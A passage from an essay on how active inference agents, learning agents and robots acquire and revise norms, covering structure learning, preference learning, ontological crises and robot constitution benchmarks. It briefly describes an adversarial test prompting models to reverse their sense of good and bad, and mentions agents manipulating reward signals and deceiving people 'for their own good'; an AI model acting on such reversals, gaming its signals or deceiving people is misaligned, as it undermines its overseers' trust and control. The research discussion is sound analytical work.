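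These results cover only linear, weakly coupled systems. Aguilera and colleagues expect nonlinear systems to fit the assumptions no better because their parts are more interdependent, which is reasonable but unproven. The problem with averages also depends on the version of the principle, since later work claims only that systems look, on average, as if they perform inference. Aguilera and colleagues argue that this weaker claim still has practical and conceptual problems.

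### Restless systems

Kiverstein and colleagues accept that adaptivity occurs when an agent's dynamics change abruptly, and that the agent's history matters. They think the critics go wrong because the free energy principle covers so many kinds of systems. The past is irrelevant to how two pendulums synchronize, but it may matter to an agent that plans.

An agent that minimises expected free energy has to explore as well as pursue its goals, and exploring can temporarily raise its free energy. Kiverstein and colleagues argue that the agent needs metastable dynamics to balance the two. In a metastable system, the parts tend both to coordinate and to act independently, so the system moves between patterns without a push from outside and never settles permanently into one. They suggest that in obsessive-compulsive disorder this flexibility weakens and the person becomes trapped in a cycle of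 behaviour.

Their best example is Tschantz and colleagues' simulation of a bacterium looking for food. The simulated agent switches between running and tumbling according to how its free energy changes, and it learns the effects of tumbling as it goes. This is good evidence that an active inference agent can regulate its own movements, but weaker evidence that it can develop historically, since both movements were available to it from the start.

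The same doubt applies to metastability. A restless infant might switch unpredictably between sitting, rolling and crawling without ever discovering how to walk. Switching among existing patterns can make her next move depend on her last few, but it does not explain where a new pattern comes from. Kiverstein and colleagues wrote that they knew of no formal models of adaptive active inference with metastable dynamics. In their conclusion, they list whether the free energy principle can describe metastable systems as an open question.

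They also accuse the critics of a "literalist fallacy". They argue that a useful model can contain deliberate distortions, so a real organism may break the model's assumptions for a time while conforming to them on average. They suggest that temporary violations of the Markov blanket condition make memory possible and let an agent change its relation to its surroundings.

This is a good defence of many uses of the model. A doctor can treat a resting adult's temperature as steady without denying that people have fevers. The defence works less well for development, because the assumptions fail just when the infant does what we want to explain. Di Paolo and colleagues compare the situation to trying to deduce the shape of the Earth from a theory that assumes it is flat. The assumption is fine for planning a garden, but nobody can work out from the theory when to stop using it.

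### A target that the organism never reaches

Bogotá disputes that the steady-state version of the principle describes organisms as stationary. The mathematics implies that an organism would reach its steady state given enough time, but the world keeps disturbing it. Someone who takes shelter from a heat wave has avoided death without reaching ideal conditions, and will soon face another problem. The organism therefore tends toward its steady state but may never reach it.

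This is a fair correction to anyone who thinks the principle describes an animal that has stopped changing. The person in the heat wave does a great deal, but her target stays the same, and changing a norm means changing the target. Similarly, the rider who tries to stand half a metre from strangers can fail to keep that distance every day of his life without ever coming to think it is the wrong distance.

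Bogotá grants that the assumption may be too restrictive for complex organisms, and that it is far from clear how useful it is for an animal that undergoes metamorphosis. A caterpillar and the butterfly it becomes can survive under very different conditions, so a single set of ideal states would describe neither well. The proposed fallback is to use the steady-state version only for very simple organisms such as bacteria, which would leave out most of the agents that learn norms.

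### Paths instead of states

Friston and his co-authors have also developed a version of the principle about paths, set out in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2023). A path is the whole course that a system takes through its states over time. The older version describes which states are probable for a system, while this one describes which paths are probable and treats the most probable path as one of "least action", by analogy with physics.

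As Bogotá explains, the path-based version does not need the steady-state assumption. For example, the crawler with a 1 per cent daily chance of becoming a walker has a steady state that contains no crawling, but the probabilities of her paths describe her development quite well. She has a 37 per cent chance of still being a crawler after 100 days and a chance of under 3 per cent after a year. The first premise of the incompatibility argument is therefore false of this version. Di Paolo and colleagues directed their argument at the older one.

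The newer version still does not explain how walking becomes possible for an agent whose model does not include it. A path runs through states, and in this example the modeller included the walking stage before the infant took a step. Bogotá calls the resulting behaviour "Red Queen dynamics", after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place. The image suits a body that replaces its molecules and keeps its form, but it suits a child less well because she develops between nine months and two years.

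A probable path of development is also not necessarily a correct one. Some children walk without ever crawling, which is unusual but not a mistake. If a theorist used the most common path as the standard, these children would count as having gone wrong, and the distinction between what is usual and what is correct would again be lost.

### A theory of life and a way of writing programs

The claim that the free energy principle fails as a theory of life is different from the claim that active inference programs cannot model agents whose norms change. People often treat evidence for the first as if it supported the second.

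The arguments support the first claim fairly well if it is limited to the steady-state version. Probabilities do not stay constant during development, and even this version's defenders rely on the times when its assumptions fail. The path-based version avoids the main objection, but its supporters tend to claim less for the principle. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) presents it as a general description of things that meet a certain definition, rather than a falsifiable theory of how they behave. It compares the principle to the principle of least action, which doesn't teach anyone to throw a ball but does allow a physicist to simulate the ball's flight. Bogotá similarly treats the free energy principle as a way of modelling organisms, and relies on enactivism to explain what makes them alive. Read this way, the principle no longer offers a theory of life,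 so it is hard to refute as one.

The arguments give much less support to the second claim. A programmer can run the lift model without assuming that the newcomer has reached a steady state. The newcomer's forecasts changed with experience, and so did her preferences when she learned them by counting, although the preferences got worse. Aguilera and colleagues say that theories such as active inference do not depend entirely on the mathematics their paper criticises, though these theories draw much of their support from it. Di Paolo and colleagues do not object to active inference models as research tools, provided that researchers can say when the assumptions hold.

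Only the infant who learns to walk presents a direct problem for programs. A program whose model includes only crawling movements will not produce walking, but that is a limitation of one design, and programmers can let an agent add to its own model. Such a program, if it worked, would answer the objection, but it would not show that the free energy principle explains life or that the program had norms of its own. Kiverstein and colleagues discuss Froese and Taguchi's argument that a simulated agent can only act as if it had norms, because, unlike an organism, it does not keep itself in existence through its actions.

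Enactivism does not automatically explain revision either. Di Paolo and colleagues say that a chance event can become locked in and alter the rest of a person's life, perhaps including her norms. That change would be drift rather than revision unless there had been some reason against her earlier norms. Similarly, a caterpillar that becomes a butterfly switches from leaves to nectar without discovering that it was wrong to eat leaves.

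## Agents that learn new model structure and new preferences

Researchers have built programs that add variables to their own models, and others that learn what to prefer. Each design lets the agent change a part of the model that was fixed for the newcomer in the lift. The designers were mostly not thinking about norms, so we have to infer from the algorithms and results what would happen to a standard inside such an agent.

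### How a variable enters a model, and how it leaves

The newcomer's model had no variable for infection. Suppose a notice in the lobby now shows her each morning whether there is an outbreak. She can keep using one probability that riders will be at ease when she stands near them, or she can add a link from the notice to the riders' mood and use two probabilities, one for outbreaks and one for ordinary mornings. In structure learning, she chooses between the two models by comparing their evidence, which is the probability each model gave to everything she observed.

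Suppose she has stood near strangers on ten ordinary mornings, nine of which went well, and on ten outbreak mornings, three of which went well. If she initially considered every probability of ease equally likely, the model with the link makes this sequence of faces about 18 times as probable as the model without it, so she should add the link. If six out of ten had gone well on both kinds of morning, the model with the link would make the faces only half as probable as the simpler model would, because it has a second probability to estimate that doesn't improve the fit. The comparison already penalizes larger models in this way, so she doesn't need a separate penalty for size.

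Bayesian model reduction works in the other direction, from a large model to a smaller one. A modeller fits the large model once and uses the result to calculate how much evidence a smaller version would have had, without fitting the smaller one. Suppose the newcomer's model allows three outcomes when she stands apart (ease, unease and a quarrel), and she starts with an imaginary count of one for each. Over 20 rides she sees ease 16 times, unease four times and no quarrels. The probability of a quarrel under her model was 1/3 on the first ride, 1/4 on the second and 1/22 on the twentieth. The probabilities of no quarrel on each ride multiply to 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 21/22 = 1/11. A model without quarrels would therefore have had 11 times the evidence, so model reduction removes that outcome.

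Da Costa and colleagues recommend this method, but only after collecting plenty of data. They also want structure to change more slowly than parameters, and pruning to be slower still. The main obstacle is the size of the search, since the number of possible causal networks grows faster than exponentially with the number of variables. They suggest starting agents with some core knowledge, such as the difference between objects and agents.

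Both steps can go wrong for an agent with norms. The newcomer still adds infection to her model only if it helps her predict faces, however much it affects people's health. She prunes quarrels from her model, but there may have been none only because she kept her distance. An agent that successfully follows a norm seldom sees what the norm prevents, so it gathers evidence for a model in which that thing never happens. After the pruning, her model can no longer represent one of her reasons for standing apart. A designer could protect such states from pruning, but would have to decide which ones mattered.

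### An arcade player that starts without a model

*Gradient-Free De Novo Learning* (Friston, Parr and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that learns a small arcade game from scratch. A ball bounces around a box of 12 by 9 pixels, with a paddle at the bottom and rows of targets at the top. Hitting any target removes its whole row, but only the central targets earn a reward. The player incurs a loss by missing the ball or, in most cases, by letting a falling bomb land on the paddle. The program receives 111 input channels: the 108 pixels, a reward signal, a punishment signal and the paddle's position.

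The program learns in three phases. In the first, the paddle moves at random for 10,000 frames while the program groups the channels that carry information about one another. This produces the outline of a two-level model whose tables are still empty.

In the second phase, the program fills the tables from short random games that happen to include a reward. It adds a state whenever it encounters a new combination of events, and a link whenever one state follows another for the first time. After each game, it removes transitions into punished states and any state with no known path to or from a goal (a state that includes a reward) within 32 steps. The program repeats this process until the model contains 64 goals that can all be reached from one another, which took about 170 games. By then the model had more than 2,000 states, and removing those that led nowhere left 986.

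The program controls the paddle only in the last phase, when it always takes the shortest known path to the nearest goal. It played 50 games of 200 frames each. In every game, including the first, it collected 11 rewards without a loss, the most possible in that time. When Friston and colleagues stopped the second phase early, at 32 connected goals, the program began to miss the ball after about 200 frames.

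This is an impressive result for a model that started with no states, though the game is tiny. According to Da Costa and colleagues, a related program called AXIOM masters several arcade games within 10,000 steps. Friston and colleagues describe the method as needing only data, but that data includes reward and punishment signals, and whoever designed the game decided that central targets were worth more than the ones beside them. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes some observations already count as rewarding and others as punishing. The program learns how its world works and how to reach rewarding outcomes, but the designers decide which outcomes are rewarding.

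The pruning also leaves the finished model with almost no representation of failure. Friston and colleagues compare this to learning to ride a bicycle without learning all the ways to fall off. This is efficient for playing a game, but it would be an odd way to hold a norm. A rider who kept her distance only because her model did not represent crowding could not recognise it when someone else crowded a rider.

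When the less practised player missed the ball, its free energy jumped by 20 nats or more, and further learning generally corrected the problem. The jump shows that something unexpected happened, but free energy also rises when the agent has made no mistake, as when the last row of targets disappears and the ball returns at an unpredictable spot. As with Birch's bees, more evidence is needed to show that the agent attributed the problem to its own play.

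Friston and colleagues doubt that the method could ever learn chess. It searches for goals that an agent can reach repeatedly, whereas a game of chess ends at checkmate. Many obligations also end once they are met. Someone who returns a borrowed umbrella has done what she ought to do, and does not need to be able to return it again.

### The bacterium and the bad bootstrap

The arcade player collects its first data by moving at random, so its early beliefs cannot bias what it sees. But animals have to act on their beliefs while they are still learning, which can keep them from finding out that they are wrong. Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020) studied this problem with a simulated bacterium in *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*. They chose the bacterium as a simple test case and do not claim that it is biologically realistic.

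The bacterium senses only whether it is facing up or down a chemical gradient. Like *E. coli*, it can run or tumble, but it has to learn what each action does in each situation. Its preference for facing up the gradient is built in. Tschantz and colleagues compared four ways of choosing actions during learning. A goal-directed learner chooses the action it expects to produce the preferred reading. An exploratory learner chooses the action from which it expects to learn the most about the effects of its actions. An active inference learner uses expected free energy, which adds these two considerations together, and a random learner ignores both.

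The researchers trained 300 models of each kind for various lengths of time, then placed each bacterium 400 units from the source of the chemical and gave it 1,000 steps to get there. Every bacterium chose its actions by expected free energy, so any differences came from what had been learned in training. The exploratory and random learners had the most accurate models, and the goal-directed learners had the least accurate. The active inference learners also had less accurate models than the exploratory learners, but they needed the least training to reach the source. They had concentrated on learning what happens when a bacterium runs while facing up the gradient, which is most of what it needs to know to reach the source.

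The goal-directed learners hardly improved on average, however long they trained. After 4,000 steps of learning, 36 per cent of them could not climb the gradient at all, and training for 10,000 steps made no difference. All the other learners could climb at least some of the way.

Tschantz and colleagues examined one of the failures, a bacterium that had wrongly learned that tumbling was the best way to keep facing up the gradient, even when it was already facing up. It therefore tumbled all the time and never ran often enough to discover that running works better. They call this a "bad bootstrap", in which a poor model leads to poor actions, and the resulting data keep the model poor. When they gave an active inference learner a model with the same fault, it also began by tumbling. But after about 900 steps it had little left to learn from tumbling, while running was still uncertain and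 so worth trying. It ran, discovered its error, and kept running.

The newcomer could fall into the same trap. She thinks that riders will be at ease only 30 per cent of the time if she stands near them, so she usually stands apart and gets few chances to find out that people here don't mind. If she also wanted to learn, she would occasionally stand closer, at the risk of making strangers uncomfortable. That could help her revise a rule she follows for their comfort, since the rule depends on facts about them.

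Curiosity of this kind does not test the preference itself. When Tschantz and colleagues reversed the preference, the goal-directed and active inference learners specialised in running down the gradient instead. A learner could discover everything about running and tumbling without discovering that the chemical was useless to it. Barandiaran and Egbert's simulated cell faced the same risk.

The bacterium also shows how pruning can tie a model to the agent's current goal. Tschantz and colleagues used Bayesian model reduction to count the redundant parameters in each learner's model, and found the most in the active inference learners. Among the goal-directed learners, the parameters most often judged redundant described running when facing down the gradient and tumbling when facing up it. Those actions are useless for climbing, but the bacterium would need them if it ever had reason to descend.

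### Agents that come to prefer what they meet

*Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (Sajid, Tigas and colleagues, 2021) describes agents whose preferences change. The mechanism, called Pepper, starts after an agent has learned a model of its world. The researchers then freeze that model, so only the preferences can change.

At the start, the agent prefers every state equally. It spends an episode acting on its current preferences and on its interest in gaining information. Afterwards it updates a count, d, for each kind of state:

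d ← d + αs

Here s is how much of that state the agent encountered, and α is a learning rate. The agent's preference for a state is that state's count divided by the total of all the counts. Suppose there are 64 kinds of state, each with a count of 1 and so a preference of 1/64, or about 1.6 per cent. If the agent spends 30 steps of a 50-step episode in one of them and the learning rate is 1, its preference for that state rises to 31/114, or about 27 per cent. The agent is then more likely to go there in the next episode, which raises the count again.

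Sajid and colleagues studied how agents learn preferences in FrozenLake, a game where an agent moves around a grid of ice with holes in it. Players normally earn 10 points for reaching a goal and lose a quarter of a point for entering a hole, but in this version nobody told the agents that either was good or bad. On a map that never changed, the agents settled in a small patch and stayed there, episode after episode. When the map changed every 20 steps, they explored more widely. When it changed at every step, they ignored the changes and headed for whichever of two favourite places was closer to where they started.

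In another test, the agents moved around a three-dimensional room with coloured tiles on the floor. They developed a strong preference for looking at the grey walls. Those that started an episode beside a wall stayed there.

The newcomer's preferences went wrong in the same way when she learned them by counting. The method extends beyond one program. *Geometric Methods for Sampling, Optimisation, Inference and Adaptive Agents* (2022) lists inferring preferences from past observations and actions as the first step of the basic active inference algorithm. An agent that comes to prefer whatever it encounters cannot keep judging its situation bad. If someone moved a FrozenLake agent to a distant part of an unchanged map, the agent would at first score its new surroundings poorly. But if it could not get back, its counts would grow there too, and in time it would prefer the place where it was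 stuck.

People's preferences also adapt to their circumstances, but a surgeon who gets used to the sight of blood still disapproves of stabbing. An agent whose preferences came only from counts of what it had observed would have no separate moral judgment of this kind.

Sajid and colleagues also tried a version that forgets its preferences after five episodes. One agent gradually came to prefer a different kind of state. Unlike the fixed 0.9 in the lift model, this preference can change and change back. The change was also drift, because the agent had encountered nothing that counted against its old preference and had only spent its recent time elsewhere.

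Sajid and colleagues warn that learned preferences may conflict with objective goals, and give kleptomania as an example. Designers who use Pepper give up their clearest means of controlling what an agent does, so Sajid and colleagues advise against using it for autonomous vehicles unless someone first establishes firm preferences under supervision. This supervision would make the agent safer by restoring the designer's standard.

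### Learning what other agents prefer

An agent might instead get its standards from the preferences of those around it. Da Costa and colleagues propose agents that learn the structure of other agents' models. A person's model includes her preferences, so an agent that learns the model also learns what she wants. The agent could observe what she sees and does, assume that she acts to minimise expected free energy, and infer the model that best explains her choices. Researchers in computational psychiatry already do this when they select the model that best fits a patient's decisions. The task is much easier if the agent assumes that the other person's model is the same as its own, but that assumption would mislead a newcomer about someone with different preferences, such as a rider who enjoys unsettling strangers.

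Da Costa and colleagues define an agent's well-being as the logarithm of the evidence for its model, and harm as the negative of that number. They use these definitions to sketch a version of the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or allow one to come to harm. Their agent's only preferences concern how much harm a particular person suffers, and they assign low harm a far higher probability than high harm. Because expected free energy also penalises ambiguity, the agent has a reason to find out how the person is doing, for instance by asking her. The scheme exists only on paper, and in 2024 Da Costa and colleagues wrote that the ability to represent agents with different models "remains to be developed".

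Unlike the FrozenLake agents, such an agent would have a measure of whether things were going well other than its own contentment. But this measure has the same problem that Colombo found in equating what is good for people with what is probable. For the rider who enjoys unsettling strangers, relaxed faces are improbable, so an agent devoted to him would reduce his "harm" by helping him frighten people. Someone who has come to expect insults would also count as doing rather well while people insulted her.

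Da Costa and colleagues also recognise that understanding what others want is as useful for manipulating them as for helping them, and that even a benevolent agent might decide to deceive people for their own good. An agent that learned everyone's preferences perfectly would still need a standard for deciding which preferences to serve.

### When the model behind a norm is replaced

The preferences discussed so far concern states that stay in the agent's model. An agent that can replace its model may find that the new one does not contain the thing it valued. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things that exist in a model. The paper's example is an agent that wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces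 classical physics with quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, and its goal then has no clear meaning.

An agent can avoid the crisis if its goals are defined in terms of sensory signals, which stay the same whatever model it uses. The arcade player's goals are defined this way. At the end of training, Friston and colleagues merged states that predicted the same rewards, punishments and paddle positions, which shrank the model from 1,037 states to about 700. The program kept its goal because the reward channel had not changed, although it hit an unrewarded target a couple of times to keep the ball in play. De Blanc finds this solution unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent usually care about what it does to the world, and a signal is only a stand-in that the agent might learn to manipulate.

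De Blanc's own method translates the agent's goal from the old model into the new one. He looks for a pair of maps between the models' states, one in each direction, that makes the two models behave as much alike as possible. The maps use probabilities where the match between states is uncertain. To test a pair, he translates a state of the new model into the old one, predicts the result of an action there, and translates the prediction back. The result should be close to the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also give similar predictions of what the agent will sense. He measures the mismatches by Kullback–Leibler divergence and adds them up. Each new state then takes on the value of the old state to which it corresponds.

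He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five places. A computer search, run ten times from random starting points, found a map that matches the old ends to the new ones almost perfectly. Under this map, the agent should still go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

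The new middle place has no clear counterpart. The map assigns it to the old second place with probability 0.503 and to the old third place with probability 0.496. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second place, the middle would have been given about half of that value. That half would reflect only how well the middle matches each of the two old places, not how good it is to stand there.

de Blanc presents his method as a first attempt. It is too slow for large models, and it assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and the same possible actions. Its more basic limitation appears when the match is perfect.

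### One state becomes two

Suppose the newcomer gives ease among the other riders a value of 1 and unease a value of 0. Then a colleague tells her that some of the people who look relaxed are not content at all. They are resigned, having given up hope that anyone will leave them room. Her old state "at ease" splits into two new ones, which look exactly the same from the outside. She also has a new choice, because a friend has lent her a guard's jacket, and few riders dare to object to a guard. Her new model gives these probabilities:

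| Where she stands | Content | Resigned | Uneasy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Apart | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Near, in the jacket | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

Adding the first two columns gives 0.30, 0.80 and 0.95 as the old model's probabilities of ease. The best map therefore assigns both "content" and "resigned" to "at ease" with certainty. With this map, the old and new models give the same probabilities for every face and for the effect of every action, so no mismatch remains.

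When she carries her values over to the new model, contentment and resignation both get a value of 1. Standing apart is then worth 0.80 and standing near in the jacket 0.95, so she should put on the jacket and stand near people. If she valued only contentment all along, standing apart is worth 0.70 and standing near in the jacket only 0.05. She cannot tell from the map which of these is right, because it is based on how the two models behave, and they behave the same way whichever she valued.

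Preferences written as probabilities, as in active inference, make the problem worse. She now has to divide her preference of 0.9 for ease between the two new states. De Blanc works with values rather than preferred probabilities, but one could try to divide it using his second map, from old to new. Across the three actions, contentment makes up about 41 per cent of the old state and resignation 59 per cent, and the best map follows those proportions. She would then prefer contentment with a probability of 0.37 and resignation with 0.53. Like the agents that stared at grey walls, she would favour resignation because it was more common.

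de Blanc suggests studying how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes. The newcomer would probably ask herself why she had wanted the others to be at ease. If she wanted not to impose on them, the resigned riders show that she was wrong to judge herself by their faces, and she has a reason to adopt a better standard. If she only wanted a ride without complaints, the jacket is a good idea. The old model contained a single number for ease, and that number would have been the same in either case.

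## Robots and other artificial agents that are given norms

Engineers can give a robot a norm by building it into the robot's preferences, writing it as a rule in ordinary language, or training the robot's neural network until its weights, the numbers it learns, produce the right behaviour. The method affects who can change the norm later. Enactivists doubt that any of these methods would make the norm the robot's own.

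### A solid line and a siren

*Normative active inference* (Constant, Albarracin and Friston, 2025) builds two traffic rules into a simulated self-driving car. The car starts in the left lane, and its goal is to reach the right one. It may cross a dashed line but should stay in its lane if the line is solid. If it detects an emergency vehicle's siren, however, it should move over to let the vehicle pass, even across a solid line. Other drivers honk at a car that crosses a solid line, even in an emergency.

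Constant and colleagues considered whether a law affects what people do by changing their preferences, their beliefs about what will happen, or the context that determines which of their preferences apply. They chose the last. They found it implausible that laws change preferences immediately, since a teenager who hears that the drinking age has dropped from 18 to 14 does not suddenly start to prefer alcohol to chocolate.

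The car has a table of preferences for each context, whereas the newcomer in the lift had only one table. It mildly prefers the right lane in normal traffic, strongly prefers it in an emergency, and always dislikes honking. It also has to infer which context it is in, and starts by giving an emergency a probability of 12.5 per cent. It expects to hear a siren 87.5 per cent of the time in an emergency and 12.5 per cent of the time otherwise. By Bayes' rule, one siren raises the probability of an emergency to 50 per cent, and a second raises it to 87.5 per cent if the context has not changed in between.

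Suppose, for illustration, that the right lane is worth 1 to the car in normal traffic and 4 in an emergency, and that a honk carries a penalty of 3. After one siren, the right lane is worth 2.5 on average, so the car stays behind the solid line. After two, it is worth about 3.6, so the car crosses.

Constant and colleagues tested the car with seven combinations of line and siren. With a solid line and no siren, the car drove up to the decision point and stayed in its lane. With a siren, it crossed the solid line despite the honking. When a solid line became dashed partway through, with no siren, it waited for the dashes. In each case, it did what the traffic rules required.

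It is less clear that the car has a norm about solid lines. Its preferences concern only lanes and honking, so a solid line affects its choices only as a sign that crossing will bring honks. If honks carried no penalty, a value of 1 would be enough for it to cross a solid line with no siren. The car is like the lift rider who keeps her distance only while the guard is on duty. The duty to make way does not depend on honking, but the model represents it only as a stronger preference for being in the right lane.

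Constant and colleagues distinguish two sources of "should" in such a model. One is the algorithm, since every active inference agent "should" minimise free energy, the norm that Hohwy tried to derive from existence. The other is the content of the model, including the preferences that make this particular car comply with traffic law. The first kind of norm cannot replace the second. If a programmer swapped the car's two tables, the car would cross solid lines in normal traffic and block ambulances in emergencies while still minimising expected free energy.

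Both tables were there from the start and only a programmer can change them, so the car is not revising a norm when the siren makes it cross. Constant and colleagues acknowledge that the model does not learn from experience, and describe it as a "normative module" for particular situations. They suggest that a later version could learn its preferences from how often people do things. A robot pedestrian might then pick up local customs, such as crossing an empty road on red in France but waiting in Germany. This version would have the same weakness as the newcomer who learned her preferences by counting, because in a town where drivers had stopped making way for ambulances, the car would learn not to make way either.

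### Rules written in English

In 2009, roboticists said they could not build Asimov's laws into a robot because "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Language models have since made this much easier, because an engineer can put a rule into the prompt of the model that directs the robot. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) calls a list of such rules a constitution. The team at Google DeepMind wanted to generate constitutions from realistic situations instead of relying on people to think of every danger.

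One method for writing robot rules starts with an ordinary image of a home or office. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, suggests a change that would make the scene dangerous, such as adding a chainsaw to a table, and an image generator makes the change. The vision-language model then writes good and bad instructions that a robot might receive in that scene, along with rules against following the bad ones. One such rule was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". A program then assembles the rules into a constitution, adding each one only if the constitution doesn't already cover it and it creates no ethical conflict.

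A language model can then amend the rules by repeatedly generating a situation in which a rule would give the wrong result and adding a clause to cover it. For example, Asimov's First Law could stop a robot from performing a life-saving operation, because surgery injures the patient. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm.

Sermanet and colleagues tested 339 constitutions on their ASIMOV benchmark, which measures how often a model agrees with people about which instructions are undesirable. They also ran an adversarial version, in which the prompt told the model to reverse its sense of good and bad but still follow any constitution it had. Some of the results, as percentages of agreement, were:

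| Constitution | Characters | Normal | Reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6 | 33.6 | 58.6 |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1 | 65.1 | 75.1 |
| Asimov's Three Laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5 | 54.0 | 67.7 |
| "Good Person", amended once | 929 | 88.8 | 61.3 | 75.1 |
| 32 rules from science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8 | 78.9 | 82.3 |
| 128 rules from images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7 | 80.9 | 84.3 |

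The adversarial version gives a rough idea of how much of the standard is in the text and how much is in the model's weights. The "Good Person" constitution does very well as long as the model's own idea of goodness is sound, and much worse when it is reversed. A rule such as "do not exit the fenced area" leaves less room for the model's own values. (The comparison with no constitution is not quite fair. In that condition, the researchers asked whether an instruction was undesirable, a question that the reversal affects directly. In the others, they asked whether it violated the constitution.)

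The amending step closely resembles revision, because a rule changes when a case counts against it. But the language model classifies results as wrong by standards in its weights, which amending does not change. Amending also does not always help, as the scores for Asimov's laws show. The robot has no part in the process. It receives a finished text, and the cases that led to the amendments were imaginary, so it never has to recognise one of its own actions as a mistake.

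### Understanding a rule and following it

A written rule guides a robot only if the model that reads it can apply it to what the robot sees. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, tested this ability with ASIMOV-2.0, a new version of the ASIMOV benchmark. Three of the best models of September 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, named the most likely type of injury in written scenarios 92.3 per cent of the time on average. They were worse at judging how an action would change the risk, where the best score was 74 per cent.

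Another part of the benchmark gives a model a picture and a rule about the robot's own body. For example, the robot can lift 10 kilograms with each arm, must use both arms for anything between 10 and 20, and must not lift anything heavier. The model has to point to the objects the robot can safely handle. Pointing to even one forbidden object counts as a violation. Across the models tested, violation rates ranged from 38.6 to 75 per cent.

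Google DeepMind added another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, on 30 July 2026. Parada (2026) explains in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that the robots use one model to reason about the task and another to control the motors. The benchmark tests whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe commands from the motor model, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. The scores are not in the announcement but in a separate technical report. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the new reasoning model improved significantly on the older kind of test, which measures how well a model keeps to physical constraints. The model also stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and restarted it once the area was clear.

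These benchmarks measure whether a robot follows norms that people have already chosen, so a robot could get a perfect score without being able to tell a good norm from a bad one.

### Norms in the weights

The motor model in such a robot is a vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions into movements. Engineers train it largely on examples of tasks, and any norm it learns this way is spread across its weights. People have to infer the norm from what the robot does, because they can't read it in the weights as they could read a constitution.

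Task success is a poor guide to whether a robot follows these norms. A robot can put a moka pot on the burner and hit something else on the way. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) discusses *SafeVLA-Bench*, which checks simulated robots for this kind of fault. Policies that completed more than 90 per cent of their tabletop tasks were unsafe in 18 to 28 per cent of episodes. Even if every failed episode was unsafe, at least 8 per cent of all episodes were both successful and unsafe.

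Robots can learn new skills from fairly little data. Parada writes that Google DeepMind's smaller motor model can adapt to a new two-armed robot within a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. People are still much quicker. The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* cites Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at DeepMind, as saying that people adjust after one or two mistakes.

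Further training can also harm a network. Rafiee and Sutton mention two such problems from research on continual learning. In catastrophic forgetting, training on a new task changes weights that an old task relied on, so performance on the old task collapses. In loss of plasticity, a network that has trained for a long time becomes worse at learning anything new. Either could affect a norm. Forgetting might remove a robot's habit of carrying knives with the blade down, and loss of plasticity might prevent it from learning a better way to carry them.

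Parada's figures measure how quickly a robot acquires a skill, but not whether it is as careful afterwards. Jindal and colleagues came closest to measuring carefulness separately from skill. They trained a model on 200 pictures with rules about what the robot could handle, and penalised it whenever it pointed to a forbidden object. Its violation rate fell below that of every major model they had tested, with no statistically significant effect on its pointing accuracy. But the model was trained in a laboratory rather than on the job, and the rules stayed the same throughout.

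To find out whether a robot's norms changed after deployment, researchers would have to test more than its success rate. Suppose a household robot keeps hot drinks away from the edge of the table because a child could pull them down. It then spends a year with a family that has no children, and starts putting mugs wherever there is room. It spills no more than before, so a test of its skill would not reveal the change. Researchers would learn more from watching what it does when a two-year-old visits. If the robot had learned that the edge matters only when children are around, it should immediately start moving mugs back. If its habit had faded, it would keep leaving mugs near the edge until the child got burned or someone retrained it.

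### Two questions about an agent's standards

An enactivist would say that all these robots lack something more basic. Rafiee and Sutton ask whether an artificial agent can evaluate its own behaviour, and whether its criteria for success come from the agent itself or from outside.

They think most AI systems do badly on both. A program that learns from labelled examples can't check whether an answer is right unless someone supplies the label. A classical planner can check whether it has reached its goal, but it doesn't assess its progress, and somebody else chose the goal. A control system does better on the first question because it continually measures how far it is from its target. Reinforcement learning does better still on the first question but no better on the second, because its reward comes from outside.

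Some researchers have tried to make the criteria less dependent on the designer. In intrinsic motivation, an agent generates its own rewards, often for getting better at predicting or controlling something. A kitchen robot might experiment with a tap until its predictions about the tap stopped improving, then move on to the drawers. In goal discovery, an agent constructs or reinterprets its objectives from experience. A robot arm that pushes a puck to the wrong spot can use the attempt to learn how to push the puck there.

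Rafiee and Sutton see both methods as steps towards agents with their own standards, but they conclude that normativity arising from an agent's own organisation "remains unrealized". This seems right, and each method also has its own weakness as a source of norms. The designer still decides that learning progress is worth having, and a robot could make learning progress by finding new ways to break plates. Goal discovery makes good use of failures, but an agent that always reinterpreted its objectives to fit what it had done could never do anything wrong.

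It is also unclear how to answer the second question. Rafiee and Sutton leave open what an artificial agent would have to maintain to count as maintaining itself, but suggest battery charge, intact hardware or learned competence. A robot that had to find its own power would have a standard it could fail to meet, much as a bacterium does. A network of self-sustaining habits, which some enactivists call sensorimotor autonomy, might give it more standards. But neither the need for power nor the habits would give it a reason to keep hot drinks away from children, unless children's injuries disrupted its power supply or its habits.

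### The case for norms that a robot cannot change

Many engineers would not want a robot to have norms of its own in this sense. Asimov's Third Law requires a robot to protect its own existence, but only when this does not conflict with protecting or obeying people. If a robot's standards all came from keeping itself going, it would need another source for that order of priority.

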